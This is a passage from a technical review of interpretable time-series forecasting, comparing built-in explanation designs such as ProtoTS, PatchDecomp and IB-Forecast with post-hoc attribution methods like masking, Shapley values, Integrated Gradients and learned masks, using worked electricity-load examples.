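With the feed-forward bottleneck, squared error fell from 0.280 to 0.207 on Electricity, hardly changed on Weather and rose from 0.155 to 0.174 on ETT. In the same table, the plain autoregression beat all the networks on most datasets, with an error of 0.006 on Weather. Van Sprang and colleagues take this as a sign that the series contain many linear relationships. But the linear models of Zeng and colleagues never got below 0.176 on Weather, so the autoregression was probably solving an easier task, such as forecasting one variable instead of 21.

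### Blends of typical days

In ProtoTS, the readable quantity is a set of similarity scores. Peng and colleagues store a number of prototypes, each with a curve pᵢ and a position μᵢ in the network's internal space. A network condenses the window and its covariates into a vector z, and the forecast is

ŷ = Σᵢ sᵢ pᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(−d(z, μᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(z, μⱼ))

and d is a distance. A forecast for tomorrow might be 70% winter workday and 30% holiday.

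The prototypes form a tree. In one case study, training started with six broad patterns, such as summer and holidays, and then split each into two finer ones. A rule proposes splitting a prototype further when the forecasts that rely on it have large errors. An expert can also choose which prototypes to split. Someone who knew that load changes over the course of the Spring Festival split the festival's prototype in two, and the squared error for the festival fell from 0.099 to 0.090.

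Because the scores in the equation are positive and add up to one, the forecast for 6 p.m. always lies between the lowest and highest prototype values for that hour. Unless another step rescales the curves, the forecast cannot exceed the highest prototype value, even during a cold spell more severe than any the prototypes represent.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether people understood the explanations. They showed 24 people forecasts with explanations and asked about the inputs, for example which season the day belonged to. People answered correctly 77% of the time with ProtoTS, 64% with the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 62% with the covariate version of N-BEATS. However, people could correctly guess summer from a curve that looks like a summer day even if the model had relied on something else, because the network that computes z is opaque.

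### Contributions that add up to the forecast

Of the designs so far, only the linear ones let a user trace megawatts back to particular readings. Additive models also allow this, but their basic form is too rigid for time series because the contribution of the 6 p.m. reading cannot depend on anything else in the window.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, relaxed this restriction in a model named GATSM. With a single attention head, its prediction is

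ŷₜ = Σᵤ Σₘ aₜᵤ fₘ(xᵤₘ)

where fₘ is a learned curve for variable m that applies at every time step, and aₜᵤ is the attention weight of past step u. A user can plot fₘ to see how temperature affects load in general, read aₜᵤ to see which hours counted this time, and multiply the two to get an exact contribution. The reason an hour received its weight is hidden, because the weights depend on the whole history.

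Kim and colleagues compared 16 models on eight datasets, most of them for classification or for predicting a single value. GATSM had the best average rank, but on the air quality dataset it explained only 58% of the variance, while a Transformer explained 71%. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to interactions between variables that an additive model cannot represent.

Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, kept the form of an autoregression and let a network choose new coefficients for every window:

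x̂ₙ,ₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ Σₗ αₙᵢₗ xᵢₗ

Each α is the product of a relevance score between 0 and 1 and a signed strength, so the user can see which variables, at which lags, raised or lowered the forecast. The model predicts only one step ahead, so for a 24-hour horizon an analyst would have to trace the contributions through every earlier prediction.

PatchDecomp, by Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026), in *PatchDecomp*, covers the whole horizon at once. It normalises the window and cuts it into patches, which are runs of consecutive readings. It encodes each patch separately, so that no information passes between patches at this stage. A single attention layer then combines them, and everything after it is linear. The forecast for step h is therefore an exact sum over patches,

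ŷₕ = μ + σ Σₙ cₙₕ

where μ and σ are the window's mean and standard deviation and cₙₕ is the contribution of patch n.

With 24-hour patches, the load window gives four curves, one for each past day. At 6 p.m., the mean might contribute 1,000 megawatts, today 120, yesterday 50 and the two earlier days 15 each. Tomioka and Yoshimura fixed the patch length in advance because a contribution from "17 hours" of data would mean little to a user. In an example from the Belgian electricity market, the latest day's prices and the next day's planned load and generation contributed most. When they retrained the model with different random seeds, the contributions of the patches stayed roughly the same, while the weights of the Temporal Fusion Transformer changed considerably in some markets. PatchDecomp cannot yet show the contribution of inputs that never change, such as a product category.

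In these three models, a contribution is not the same as an effect. Write the forecast as ŷ = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) xᵢ, with coefficients that depend on the window. The native explanation consists of the terms αᵢxᵢ. But if a reading changes slightly, the forecast changes at the rate

∂ŷ/∂xᵢ = αᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ ∂αⱼ/∂xᵢ

The last term is there because changing one reading also changes the coefficients of the others. In a plain autoregression it is zero. In PatchDecomp, masking today's patch would shift attention towards the other days, which might make up for much of the lost contribution. Masking could then show a small effect even though the native explanation shows a large contribution, and both would be correct.

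### IB-Forecast step by step

In all of these designs, every reading can still influence the forecast. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) presents IB-Forecast, a model that tries to keep most of the window out of the forecast. For the load example, assume the window has a mean of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 200.

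1. Normalise the window by computing (x − μ)/σ for each variable. Today's 6 p.m. reading of 1,250 becomes 1.25.
2. Subtract a seasonal profile Q, which holds one learned value for each hour of the day. If Q is 0.9 at 6 p.m., the remaining deviation is 0.35.
3. Split the deviations D into patches. Zheng and colleagues use 12 readings per patch, so the load window has eight.
4. Score the patches with a small Transformer, which gives each one a probability of opening. The gate m is 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 otherwise.
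5. Forecast the future deviations from the open patches only, D̂ = f(m ⊙ D), where ⊙ multiplies each patch by its gate. Closed patches enter as zeros.
6. Restore the season and the level, ŷ = μ + σ(D̂ + Q). If the predicted deviation for 6 p.m. is 0.1, the forecast is 1,000 + 200 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 1,200.

To the forecasting network, a zero in step 5 means that the load followed its usual profile at the window's current level, whereas a zero in the raw load would mean a blackout. A 6 p.m. reading in a closed patch therefore counts as 1,180 megawatts, whatever the meter recorded.

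The explanation consists of the open patches, μ, σ and the profile. In this example, 1,000 megawatts come from the level and 180 from the usual evening peak. The open patches add 20 more because today ran above its profile. In Zheng and colleagues' explanation for one window of ETTh1, 16% of the patches are open. Some variables have no open patches because their level and profile are enough.

### The loss and the budget

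Training minimises

L = ‖Ŷ − Y‖² + β Σ KL(p ‖ π) + λ₁(p̄ − ρ)² + λ₂ TV(m)

with the following terms:

- ‖Ŷ − Y‖² is the squared forecast error.
- KL(p ‖ π) measures how far a gate's opening probability p is from a preset value π, which discourages the gates from passing on more information than they need.
- (p̄ − ρ)² is the sparsity budget, where p̄ is the average opening probability and ρ is the share of patches that the user is willing to have open.
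- TV(m) counts how often neighbouring gates differ, so that open patches tend to form longer stretches.

A gate that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient for training. So Zheng and colleagues add random noise to each gate's score during training, use the resulting 0 or 1 to compute the forecast, and calculate gradients as if the gate were smooth. The trained model forecasts without noise.

The budget is a target that the models can exceed. With ρ at 0.2, they opened 13.9% of patches on ETTh1, 16.8% on ETTm1 and 20.4% on Weather.

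The loss is a practical version of the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. With E for the explanation, X for the window, Y for the future and C for the level, scale and season, the aim is to minimise

−I(E; Y | C) + β I(X; E | C)

where I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B share once C is known. The explanation should contain as much as possible about the future and as little as possible about the window. Because C is already known, the gates need not spend their budget on conveying the time of day or the average load.

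The weight β also affects which inputs the gates favour. Zheng and colleagues generated series in which a short pulse determined the future and a noisier copy of it appeared elsewhere. The gates favoured the copy when β was 0.02 and the real pulse when it was 0.1. The models for ETT and Weather use 0.02. Other settings differed too, so this doesn't prove that those models select copies, but real load data do contain many nearly identical readings.

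### What the guarantee depends on

Zheng and colleagues guarantee that the forecast has the form Ŷ = g(E; C), so for a given level, scale and season, it depends only on the gates and the contents of the open patches. No post-hoc method offers this guarantee, but fixing the level, scale and season is an important condition.

The mean μ and the standard deviation come from all 96 readings, including those behind closed gates. If a cold spell raises the whole window by 100 megawatts, the deviations from the mean stay the same, so the same gates open and the forecast rises by 100 megawatts through μ alone. An operator asking why the forecast is high would find the reason in the disclosed level, not in the highlighted patches. A single reading behind a closed gate can also have a small effect. Adding 96 megawatts to it raises the mean by 1 megawatt and changes the standard deviation, and both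 changes affect every step of the forecast.

The season is outside the gates for another reason. Its profile comes from the training data, and the timestamp determines which part applies. The profile may account for most of the 6 p.m. peak, and that contribution is not attributed to any reading in the window.

Even when the level, scale and season stay fixed, a change in a closed patch can still alter the forecast. The gate network takes all the patches as input before it opens any, so the change can cause a different patch to open. The formal guarantee still holds because the gates are part of E. But Zheng and colleagues' further claim that the architecture prevents every excluded patch from influencing the forecast is true only as long as the gates stay the same.

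The explanation is also limited to which patches the model selects. The network that turns open patches into a forecast is a gated linear map on the ETT datasets and a multilayer network on the larger ones. With the multilayer network, a user knows which patches the network received but not how it combined them.

### Accuracy and the cost of closing gates

Zheng and colleagues compared forecasters on five datasets, with a look-back window of 96 steps and horizons from 96 to 720. The table gives mean squared errors on standardised data, averaged over the horizons. TQNet, a black-box network from 2025, had the lowest overall error.

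| | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Weather | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQNet (black box) | 0.441 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.277 | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| IB-Forecast | 0.438 | 0.381 | 0.383 | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.456 | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
| DLinear | 0.456 | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.581 | 0.448 | 0.487 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.420 |
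| ProtoTS | 0.601 | 0.402 | 0.548 | 0.403 | – | – |

IB-Forecast and TQNet perform about equally well, since the difference between them is smaller than the variation between training runs. ProtoTS has no overall result because training it on the Weather dataset exceeded a ten-hour limit.

The results for the older and more specialised designs need some caution. Zheng and colleagues left out the parts of the Temporal Fusion Transformer that use static or future covariates, because these datasets have none. ProtoTS was also built for data with many covariates, but here it forecast each variable on its own. The ranking also depends on the set-up. In the table above, PatchDecomp is ahead of DLinear on ETTm1. When Tomioka and Yoshimura gave the models 512 past steps, PatchDecomp had the lowest errors on ETTh1, but its error on ETTm1 with a 192-step horizon was 0.569, against 0.333 for DLinear.

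IB-Forecast's headline errors also seem to come from models trained without the 20% budget. On ETTh1 with a 96-step horizon, the headline error is 0.382, while the budgeted model that produced the explanations has an error of 0.388.

Zheng and colleagues directly measured how the budget affects error by retraining the model with ρ between 0.05 and 0.5. With 13–20% of the patches open, squared error was at most 3.4% higher than with the full window on ETTh1, 3.5% higher on ETTm1 and 2% higher on Weather. Absolute error rose by up to about 6%. On ETTm1, the increase in error shrank steadily from about 6% with 3% of patches open to almost nothing with half of them open. On ETTh1 with a 336-step horizon, closing gates lowered squared error by about half a percent, though absolute error still rose.

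They also removed parts of the model one at a time, on ETTh1 with a 96-step horizon:

| Version | Squared error | Patches open |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.388 | 13.6% |
| Forecast not gated | 0.382 | 0% |
| Soft gates instead of 0 or 1 | 0.378 | 9.9% |
| No budget term | 0.380 | 100% |
| No seasonal profile | 0.428 | 24.2% |

Without gating, the forecasting network receives the whole window and the gates no longer affect the forecast. Opening a gate therefore doesn't reduce the forecast error, and the other terms of the loss close every gate. This leaves the explanation empty, although the error falls slightly. Without the budget term, every gate opens and the error is almost the same. Soft gates let a fraction of every patch through, so patches that look closed still contribute. A developer judging by forecast error alone would prefer any of these three versions to the full model. Good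 accuracy is therefore no evidence that a native explanation is related to the forecast. In the same paper, PatchDecomp and the Temporal Fusion Transformer scored poorly on faithfulness despite their readable parts.

The seasonal profile is the only part whose removal clearly harms the forecast, raising the error by about 10%. It is also easy to interpret, since anyone can plot it as a typical day.

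### Is there an accuracy price?

Comparing an interpretable forecaster with an unrestricted version of itself shows the effect of interpretability on accuracy better than ranking different models, which differ in much more than readability. IB-Forecast, for example, owes part of its accuracy to a seasonal profile taken from CycleNet, a black-box forecaster. Compared with unrestricted versions, the loss of accuracy was about 0.05% for N-BEATS on M4 and just under 3% on the tourism series. For IB-Forecast, it was at most 3.5% in squared error on three datasets. For the concept bottleneck in the feed-forward layer, results ranged from a clear gain on Electricity to a 12% loss on ETT.

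These losses of accuracy are small partly because the restrictions are narrow. N-BEATS constrains the shape of the output, but an unconstrained network sets the coefficients. IB-Forecast limits which patches get through and uses a Transformer to select them. DLinear makes the whole computation from input to forecast readable, and its error was 18% higher than IB-Forecast's overall and 47% higher on ETTh2. A user who only needs to know which days mattered can probably find out with a loss of accuracy of a few percent. There is much weaker evidence that a fully readable computation can keep the loss that small, at least on these datasets and with short windows.

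The loss of accuracy also depends on how the useful information is spread. On three datasets with more variables, IB-Forecast's error was on average 2.4% above TQNet's for Electricity, 3.0% for solar power and 9.0% for Traffic, which has the most variables of the three. Doubling the width or depth of the gate network made almost no difference on Traffic, so a larger gate network is unlikely to close the gap. On the synthetic series with a single pulse, PatchDecomp, which could use the whole window, had about half the error of IB-Forecast (0.16 against 0.30). Zheng and colleagues consider this a worst case, because all the useful signal is in a few patches that the gates have to find.

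## How post-hoc attribution works on a forecaster

All of the interpretable designs require a new forecaster. An analyst who has to explain an existing one can only run it, perhaps compute its gradients, and turn the results into scores. The four main methods are to mask inputs one at a time, average over many combinations of masked inputs, use gradients, and search for a small set of inputs that preserves the forecast.

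The differences are easiest to see on a forecaster small enough to check by hand. The autoregression from the load example already predicts 6 p.m. tomorrow from three readings. Here it also predicts midnight, one hour after the latest reading:

6 p.m.: ŷ = 20 + 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃

midnight: ŷ = −30 + 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.8x₃

Today's 6 p.m. reading (x₁) is 1,250 megawatts, yesterday's 6 p.m. reading (x₂) is 1,200, and the 11 p.m. reading (x₃) is 700. The forecasts are 1,200 megawatts for 6 p.m. and 660 for midnight. If all three readings were 1,000, the forecasts would be 1,020 and 870.

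### Masking one cell at a time

If rᵢ is the replacement value for input i, the effect of that input on horizon step h is

φₕᵢ = ŷₕ(x) − ŷₕ(x with rᵢ in place of xᵢ)

With 1,000 megawatts as the replacement value for every reading, the scores are:

| | 6 p.m. forecast | Midnight forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 6 p.m. reading | 150 | 50 |
| Yesterday's 6 p.m. reading | 60 | −20 |
| 11 p.m. reading | −30 | −240 |

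The output has H × L × C scores per target. Scoring the full load window takes 97 runs, including one with the original window. A longer horizon adds no runs because each run returns the whole forecast.

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, also take into account how much the whole time step matters. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. For each time step, replace all its variables at once, record the absolute change in the forecast, and normalise these changes across the window.
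2. For each cell, replace it alone, record the absolute change, and multiply it by the normalised change for its time step.

In the small forecaster, each hour has only one variable, so both stages measure the same effect and WinTSR essentially squares it. If the normalisation divides by the largest change, the scores for the 6 p.m. forecast are 150, 24 and 6, compared with absolute effects of 150, 60 and 30 under plain masking. Today's reading stands out much more, although the forecaster is the same.

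With several variables, the ranking can change too. Suppose a temperature cell has an effect of 20 megawatts in an hour whose normalised effect is 0.8, and a load cell has an effect of 30 megawatts in an hour whose normalised effect is 0.4. Multiplying each cell's effect by its hour's normalised effect gives scores of 16 and 12, so the temperature cell ranks higher. Effects can also cancel within an hour. If load and temperature move a linear forecast by +30 and −30 megawatts, the hour as a whole has no effect, and both cells score zero.

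Islam and Fox tested forecasters that predict 24 hours of electricity use from 96 hours of five variables (past consumption and four calendar features). WinTSR needs 96 + (96 × 5) = 576 masked runs for each 96-hour window. Temporal Saliency Rescaling, an earlier method, recomputes a gradient-based map after each masking. It took 1,002 minutes with iTransformer, a Transformer forecaster, while WinTSR took 6.3 minutes.

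WinTSR replaces readings with random draws from a normal distribution, on the scale of the standardised inputs, so a single run can make the same reading look strong or weak by chance. For example, today's 6 p.m. reading has an effect of 210 on the 6 p.m. forecast if the draw is equivalent to 900 megawatts, but only 30 if it is equivalent to 1,200 megawatts.

### Shapley values and the choice of players

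Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are inputs, and v(S) is the payoff when only the inputs in the set S have their real values. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of players and the sum covers every set S that excludes i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, so the formula is the same average over orders as in the earlier definition.

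*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a version called Baseline Shapley, which defines the payoff v(S) as the model's output when each input outside S is replaced by a fixed value. Another version draws the replacement values from a distribution and averages the model's outputs.

Shapley values have the additivity property, which means that they add up to the total change:

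Σᵢ φᵢ = v(all inputs) − v(no inputs)

In the small forecaster, the attribution values for 6 p.m. add up to 180, the difference between the reference value of 1,020 and the forecast of 1,200. For midnight, they add up to −210, because the reference value is 870 and the forecast is 660. The same replacement values give each horizon step its own reference value. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim instead suggest, for regression, choosing the reference value first and then using training series whose predictions are close to it as replacements.

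With 96 readings as players, there are 2⁹⁶ sets, far too many to run, so many methods use fewer, larger players. Treating each variable as a player gives one score per variable and output, which doesn't show which hours mattered. Treating each chunk of time as a player keeps some of that information. The load window's four days give only 16 sets, but opposite effects within a chunk offset each other. In the small forecaster, for example, today's two readings together score 150 − 30 = 120 for the 6 p.m. forecast.

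Le Nguyen and Ifrim reduce the game to two players, a window w of consecutive steps and everything outside it:

φ(w) = ½ [f(x) − f(x without w) + f(w alone) − f(r)]

Here f(r) is the output with every input replaced. Two of these four outputs are the same for every window, so each new window takes only two more runs. Their method, TSHAP, slides the window along the series, divides each window's score by its length, and averages the results for each time step. If a ten-hour window contains today's 6 p.m. reading and nine hours with no weight, its score of 150 megawatts becomes 15 per hour, so those nine hours receive part of the credit. Le Nguyen and Ifrim acknowledge this spreading and offer a variant that merges neighbouring relevant windows and scores the merged region once.

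### TempShap and forecast error

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, make every cell a player. They replace missing cells with the variable's training mean, and they define the payoff separately for each output as the negative squared error,

v(S) = −(Y − Ŷ_S)²

where Y is the true outcome and Ŷ_S is the forecast from the cells in S. A positive score means that the cell reduced the error. TempShap therefore explains how good a forecast was, and an analyst can use it only after the outcome arrives.

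Suppose tomorrow's 6 p.m. load turns out to be 1,150 megawatts. The forecast with every reading masked, 1,020, is 130 too low and has a payoff of −16,900. The actual forecast, 1,200, is 50 too high and has a payoff of −2,500. The readings share the improvement of 14,400:

- today's 6 p.m. reading: 12,000
- yesterday's 6 p.m. reading: 4,800
- the 11 p.m. reading: −2,400

For a linear forecaster, each score is the reading's effect on the forecast times the sum of the two signed errors, here 130 − 50 = 80. If the load had been 1,110 megawatts, halfway between the two forecasts, that sum and all three scores would be zero, even though the readings would still have raised the forecast by 180 megawatts. A TempShap score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the input had no effect on the forecast.

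Zhao and colleagues also tried the forecast itself as the payoff. Across nine trained forecasters, this moved the average position of the most important variable's scores by at most 0.3 time steps, so the scores, averaged over many forecasts, fell on similar parts of the window with either payoff.

An exact calculation is impossible for most windows. In the tests, a window of climate data has 24 hours of 14 variables, or 336 cells. TempShap instead samples random orders, pairs each with its reverse, and restores the cells one at a time. Each order takes one run of the forecaster per cell, plus one for the fully masked window. With 32 pairs of orders, the default for importance profiles, the 96-reading load window would need 64 × 97 = 6,208 runs. For a linear forecaster, a single pair gives exact scores. With 32 pairs, the relative error was below 5% in five of the six nonlinear cases and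 36% in the other, a Transformer for exchange rates.

Post-hoc attribution produces a score for each combination of window, horizon step, target, past time step and variable. Zhao and colleagues average the absolute scores into a profile of when a variable matters.

TempShap's profiles were tested on synthetic data with eight variables and 24 past steps. Only two variables helped to predict the outcome, one at steps 8 to 11 and the other at steps 16 to 19. For a recurrent network trained on these data, TempShap ranked those two variables highest and placed the centres of their profiles at 9.7 and 17.0, compared with true centres of 9.5 and 17.5. In a smaller test with 12 cells, where the scores could be calculated exactly, the exact and sampled scores were both centred at 2.54, compared with a true centre of 2.5.

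This is good evidence that the scores can detect an effect confined to a few time steps. But the test was favourable because each time step carried independent information, so no other steps could replace the planted ones. In real load data, neighbouring hours carry much the same information. On the real datasets (climate, electricity transformers and exchange rates), most profiles were close to uniform across the window.

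### Gradients, from one point to a whole path

Plain saliency, the absolute value of the gradient, gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the 6 p.m. forecast and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 for midnight. Because the absolute value drops the sign, it doesn't show that a higher reading yesterday lowers the midnight forecast. The output has the same shape as for masking, but each horizon step needs its own backward pass, so the full load table takes 24 passes.

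Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input's value:

φₕᵢ = xᵢ × ∂ŷₕ/∂xᵢ

This gives 750, 360 and 70 for 6 p.m., and 250, −120 and 560 for midnight. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that multiplying by the input makes the attribution measure the effect of the input's value compared with a replacement value, here zero, rather than the response to a very small change.

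If the analyst first standardises the data by subtracting a training mean of 1,000 megawatts and dividing by the standard deviation, a zero stands for 1,000 megawatts rather than a blackout. The 6 p.m. scores, converted back to megawatts, are then 150, 60 and −30.

Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from the replacement values to the real ones:

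φₕᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ŷₕ(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

Every input has its replacement value when α is 0 and its real value when α is 1. The scores have the additivity property, which the 2017 paper describes as especially desirable when people use a model's output as a number, as with insurance premiums. The same reason applies to forecasts. In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of points on the line. With 50 points and 24 horizon steps, the load window needs 1,200 gradient computations.

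Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that this path preserves the pattern of the series. If all replacement values are zero, every load halfway along the path is half its real value, so the ratio of the evening peak to the night load is unchanged. The gradients therefore don't show how the forecast changes when that pattern breaks. Some points on the path may also be unlike anything in the training data.

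TIMING shrinks only part of the window at a time and keeps randomly chosen stretches at their real values:

φᵢ = E_M [ xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αM⊙x + (1 − M)⊙x)/∂xᵢ dα | Mᵢ = 1 ]

The random mask M is 1 for cells that shrink to zero and 0 for cells that keep their values, and E_M is the average over masks in which cell i shrinks. TIMING draws a new mask for each point on the path, so it takes about as much computation as Integrated Gradients. On hospital data, it took 0.04 seconds per patient record.

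This loses the guarantee of additivity. Jang and colleagues also define and test TIMING only for classifiers, where F is the probability of the predicted class. An analyst could use ŷₕ as F instead, but the classifier tests don't show how well that would work. On the small linear forecaster, the gradients are constant, so the masks make no difference and TIMING gives 750, 360 and 70 for the 6 p.m. forecast, the same as gradient times input.

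### Learned masks

The methods so far measure effects for a given choice of masks. Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, instead searches for a mask that hides most of the window while barely changing the output. It gives each cell a number m between 0 and 1 and replaces the cell's value with

m × x + (1 − m) × μ

where μ is, for example, the average of the same variable at neighbouring times. A value of 1 keeps the cell and a value of 0 replaces it completely. For a forecaster, Dynamask minimises

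Σₕ [ŷₕ(masked x) − ŷₕ(x)]² + λₐ ‖sort(m) − uₐ‖² + λ_c Σₜ |mₜ₊₁ − mₜ|

The first term keeps the forecast close to the original. The second pushes each m towards 0 or 1, where a is the share of cells to keep and uₐ is a list of zeros followed by ones, with the ones making up a share a of the list. The third term discourages sudden changes in the mask over time. Crabbé and van der Schaar also define an extremal mask, which uses the smallest a that keeps the change in the output below a chosen limit.

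Each window needs its own optimisation, with a forward and a backward pass at every training step. Finding the smallest a requires repeating this optimisation for different values of a. The output is one L × C mask for the entire forecast, which can be misleading when horizon steps depend on different inputs.

Suppose the mask can keep only one of the small forecaster's three readings and replaces the other two with 1,000. The total squared change over both outputs is 45,000 if it keeps the 11 p.m. reading, 50,500 if it keeps yesterday's 6 p.m. reading, and 68,500 if it keeps today's. The best mask therefore keeps the 11 p.m. reading, even though that reading has the smallest effect on the 6 p.m. forecast. A separate mask for the 6 p.m. forecast would keep today's 6 p.m. reading and give 1,170 megawatts, close to the original 1,200. Fitting a separate mask for each of 24 steps would take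 24 optimisations.

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, points out a problem with averages of neighbouring values. If a series has regular spikes, averaging flattens one of them and may change the output a lot, even when the spike is just part of the usual pattern. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. His method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a small recurrent network, NN, to produce the replacement values together with the mask. It minimises

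λ₁ Σ|m| + λ₂ Σ|NN(x)| + [ŷ(masked x) − ŷ(x)]²

where the masked input is m × x + (1 − m) × NN(x). The middle term pulls the replacement values towards zero. Without it, the network could copy the original window and the mask could be zero everywhere, which would preserve the forecast perfectly and explain nothing. In a test with known relevant inputs, reducing λ₂ from 1 to 0.1 lowered a recall score, which measures how many of those inputs the method finds, from 0.75 to 0.08.

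The size of a mask value also depends on these weights. For the 6 p.m. forecast, loads are standardised to a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. With both weights at 1, as in Enguehard's main experiments, the objective is lowest when today's 6 p.m. reading has a mask value of 0.31 and the other two have 0. The forecast from this masked input is only 1,067 megawatts. Lowering λ₁ to 0.1 raises the value for today's reading to 1 and leaves the others at 0. A low mask value can therefore result from either a strong penalty or a weak effect. As Enguehard acknowledges, it also doesn't show whether the input raised or lowered the output.

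### Where the methods agree and why they differ

Masking, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree exactly on any linear forecaster when they explain the forecast itself and use the same replacement values. If

ŷₕ = bₕ + Σᵢ wₕᵢ xᵢ

then replacing xᵢ with rᵢ changes the forecast by wₕᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Every order in the Shapley calculation gives this same amount, as in any additive model. The gradient is wₕᵢ everywhere, so the integral in Integrated Gradients equals wₕᵢ as well. All three methods return

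φₕᵢ = wₕᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ)

Ancona and colleagues prove this agreement for masking and Integrated Gradients with zeros as replacement values, and show that gradient times input gives the same result. Zhao and colleagues checked the formula on three trained DLinear models, using the forecast as the payoff. TempShap's sampled scores had a correlation of 1.00 with the formula's scores.

Apart from sampling or numerical error, two of these three methods can disagree about a forecast for three reasons. They may use different replacement values, which is why today's 6 p.m. reading can score 750 or 150. They may explain different quantities, such as the forecast and its squared error. Or the forecaster may be nonlinear, so that the effect of one input depends on the others.

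A very simple nonlinear forecaster shows how large the last difference can be. Suppose it predicts the higher of the last two evening peaks, ŷ = max(x₁, x₂), with readings of 1,250 and 1,200 and replacement values of 1,000. The forecast is 1,250, which is 250 more than when both readings are masked:

| | Today's 6 p.m. reading | Yesterday's 6 p.m. reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one at a time | 50 | 0 | 50 |
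| Shapley values | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Integrated Gradients | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Masking today's reading lowers the forecast by only 50 megawatts, because the forecaster then uses yesterday's peak instead. The Shapley value averages this effect with the 250 megawatts that today's reading adds when it is restored before yesterday's peak, which gives 150. Integrated Gradients gives today's reading all the credit, because it stays higher than yesterday's peak along the straight path from the baseline to the input.

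Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can agree on nonlinear models. The two methods agree when the model applies a separate smooth function to each input and adds the results, and also on a simple product such as x₁x₂. But on x₁x₂², with zeros as replacement values, Shapley values give each input half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives a third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂.

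Feng and colleagues also point out that functions like the maximum arise naturally in networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. In their simulations with such networks, the two methods did not differ much. But those networks had only five or eight independent inputs, so the result may not hold for a window of 96 closely related readings.

### What forecasting libraries offer

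Nixtla's neuralforecast library now offers attribution by Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, two ways of estimating Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. The feature, which is still in beta, scores past values, past and future covariates, and fixed properties of a series separately for each horizon step.

The default is Integrated Gradients, which compares the actual input with an input of all zeros. In Nixtla's tutorial on airline passenger data, the model predicts 412.8 for the actual input and 396.1 for the all-zero input at the first horizon step, so the attributions sum to only 16.7. The model rescales each window, so zero probably represents the window's typical level. Most of the forecast would then be in the all-zero prediction rather than in any input's score.

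Zeros are not neutral inputs for other models either. When Le Nguyen and Ifrim gave all-zero series to time-series classifiers trained on 49 datasets, 42 of the classifiers predicted a class with probability above 0.95.

In Nixtla's implementation, Integrated Gradients is unavailable for recurrent models that forecast one step at a time, and one of the library's scaling options breaks additivity. For probabilistic models, the library explains only the median forecast by default, and it doesn't yet support models that predict the parameters of a distribution.

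Prior Labs offers Shapley values for groups of features with its forecaster TabPFN-TS, which turns forecasting into a regression on calendar, trend and seasonal features, along with any covariates. In an example with German electricity prices, a map shows how much each group raised or lowered the forecast in different time windows. On 21 January, for instance, the forecast of electricity demand lowered the predicted price considerably. The map doesn't score individual past prices.

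## What a real-valued forecast changes, and when a weak effect is correct

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, whose outputs are categories or probabilities. A forecaster outputs quantities, such as power in megawatts. This affects which question an explanation answers and how to read its scores, but it doesn't by itself make the scores small.

### What a decision boundary provides

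Suppose the utility only wants to know whether load will exceed 1,100 megawatts at 6 p.m. tomorrow. A typical classifier computes a number z, the log-odds, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0, the probability is 0.50 and the classifier is at its decision boundary, where the answer changes from no to yes. The boundary gives explanations a natural point of comparison, because the user usually wants to know why the answer is yes rather than no. It also provides a simple test for a large effect, which is to mask the input and see whether the answer changes.

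A change in the log-odds affects the probability most near the decision boundary. Increasing the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while decreasing them from 7 to 6 lowers it by only 0.0016, from 0.9991 to 0.9975. The slope of the probability curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.0009 at log-odds of 7.

The small forecaster from the load example can serve as such a classifier if each 50 megawatts above the threshold adds one unit of log-odds. With a threshold of 1,100 megawatts, the forecast of 1,200 gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Replacing today's 6 p.m. reading with 1,000 lowers the forecast by 150 megawatts, which lowers the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the answer changes from yes to no. With a threshold of 850 megawatts, the same replacement would lower the log-odds from 7 to 4 and the probability from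 0.999 to 0.982. The forecast falls by 150 megawatts in both cases, but the probability falls by 0.61 with the first threshold and by 0.017 with the second.

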